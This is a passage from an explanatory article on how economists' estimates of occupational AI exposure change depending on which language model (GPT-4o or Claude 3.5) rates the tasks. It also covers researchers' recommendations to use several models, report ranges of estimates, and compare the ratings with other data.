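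The choice of model also affects the result for working hours. With GPT-4o's scores, a ten-point larger rise in exposure was associated with 0.31 fewer hours a week at a person's main job, compared with 0.18 fewer with Claude's. Only the estimate based on GPT-4o's scores is statistically significant. Someone who used only Claude's scores might have concluded that AI affected the number of jobs but not hours.

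Dominski and Lee argue that bias in either model is less of a concern because the models' rankings are similar, but they acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the scores are accurate.

### Which conclusions are most vulnerable

Estimates of total exposure are among the findings most sensitive to the choice of model, and can more than triple when a different model rates the tasks. Counts of "highly exposed" jobs vary even more, so a government that used one to set a retraining budget could make the budget many times too large or too small.

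Rankings that involve managers and supervisors are also unreliable. A claim that AI threatens chief executives more than accountants, for instance, may only reflect how one model interprets the task of directing other people. Lund and colleagues argue that policymakers most need reliable estimates for the jobs on which the models disagree, because those jobs depend most on judgement and relationships.

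Findings that contrast plainly physical work with plainly clerical work are safer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both rated office support and sales among the most exposed kinds of work, and construction and repair among the least. They disagreed more about the kinds in between. The three newer models that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tested also put computing first, office support second and construction last, although the pair's index measures something else.

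Even this contrast can disappear if a study uses the change in exposure instead of its level. Between the first and third stages, Claude 3.5's scores rose by 15.12 points for data entry keyers and 15.14 points for food preparation workers. Claude probably rated much of data entry as work that older software could already do, which left less room for a rise. Data entry keyers and bookkeepers are both among Claude's 40 smallest rises, but neither is among GPT-4o's.

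A contrast that is consistent across models may also be weak evidence about AI. Rai's objection, that the scores largely measure mental work, applies most strongly where the models agree.

### What Yin and colleagues recommend, and how others responded

Yin, Vu and Persico recommend that any study using AI-generated scores report results from several models, according to Northwestern University. In a passage that Lund and colleagues quote, the economists say researchers could instead develop measures that stay stable when the rater changes. Yin adds that researchers should publish a range of plausible estimates, and that policymakers shouldn't base retraining, education planning or other interventions on one model's scores. She also says she wouldn't change her own job or her child's degree subject because of a single measure.

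She doesn't want to abandon the scores, which she still considers useful indicators of where AI's capabilities are advancing fastest. This fits awkwardly with the study's own findings. If the models' rankings barely correlate, as she has said, they can't reliably show where AI is advancing. And if giving the old rubric to a new model introduces bias, the results can't show how fast it is advancing. Her position makes more sense for broad kinds of work, where the models agree much more.

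Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, similarly says governments can use the scores as a rough guide to where support might be needed, provided they make the limits clear. It puts more emphasis on collecting better data about how firms and workers use AI, so that policymakers no longer have to rely on estimates.

Lund and colleagues, at Cohere's research arm, argue that better scores alone won't be enough, because policy reports still use the 2023 scores even as researchers develop measures that they can update and check. They urge policymakers to draw on a wider range of evidence, involve workers, and prepare for several possible outcomes rather than try to predict one. They also want researchers to test AI systems on real work instead of asking a model to judge a description of it. This would address the objection that AI is rating itself, though it would cost far more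 than labelling task statements.

One of the two Financial Times writers calls using several models a relatively straightforward solution. He argues that readers can be more confident in the results if the models agree, and that the findings may reflect the models rather than the labour market if they don't. His colleague suggests that people might one day demand a second AI opinion on a loan or job application, and that companies should disclose more about the systems they use.

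The newsletter also points to a similar measurement problem in research on remote work. One study found that remote work might explain the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does. It suggested that other researchers had missed this because they used theoretical ratings of which jobs people can do from home, not actual job adverts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried both measures. The difference for young workers was 15.2 points with the advert-based measure and 17.3 points with the theoretical one. The choice of measure affected the result, but they concluded that the two studies probably disagree because they use different employment data.

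### What several models can and can't settle

Rating tasks with several models is a good test for fragile results. If an estimate changes sign when a different model does the rating, as the county estimate did, the original result is not a sound basis for policy. The test is also practical, although Dominski and Lee note that rating about 20,000 tasks costs much more with ChatGPT or Claude than with an open model. Sharing task ratings would spare other researchers the expense.

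Agreement is harder to interpret, because the models may have learned the same mistakes from the same text. Comparing AI ratings with measures from other sources is therefore a stronger test than adding another chatbot's ratings. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2025) similarly used five exposure measures from four research papers and found broadly the same results with each. But such measures may all pick up the same trends in office work that are unrelated to AI.

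A range of estimates has a different weakness, because it depends on which models a researcher includes. Without Claude, for example, the top of the range for average exposure would fall from 0.51 to roughly 0.28. Adding models can widen the range but never narrow it, even if every new model is more accurate. The range also isn't a confidence interval, so there is no reason to think the true value lies near the middle, or even inside it. Researchers could at least choose the models before seeing the employment results, so they can't pick the ones that support a preferred conclusion.

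For a workforce agency, the overlap between models' rankings may be more useful than the range. If each model listed the most exposed fifth of 705 occupations, each list would contain 141. If two models' scores correlate at 0.9 and follow a bell curve, about 106 occupations would be on both lists. The agency could start with those and ask local employers about the other 35 on each list. If the rankings were unrelated, only about 28 occupations would be on both lists, and the agency would have little reason to use either.

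Even if every model agrees on a list of exposed jobs, the agency can't tell from the list whether to help people leave those jobs or teach them to use AI in them. It could wait and support workers after they lose their jobs, which doesn't require an exposure score. But Dominski and Lee warn that help may come too late if governments wait for clear signs of disruption.
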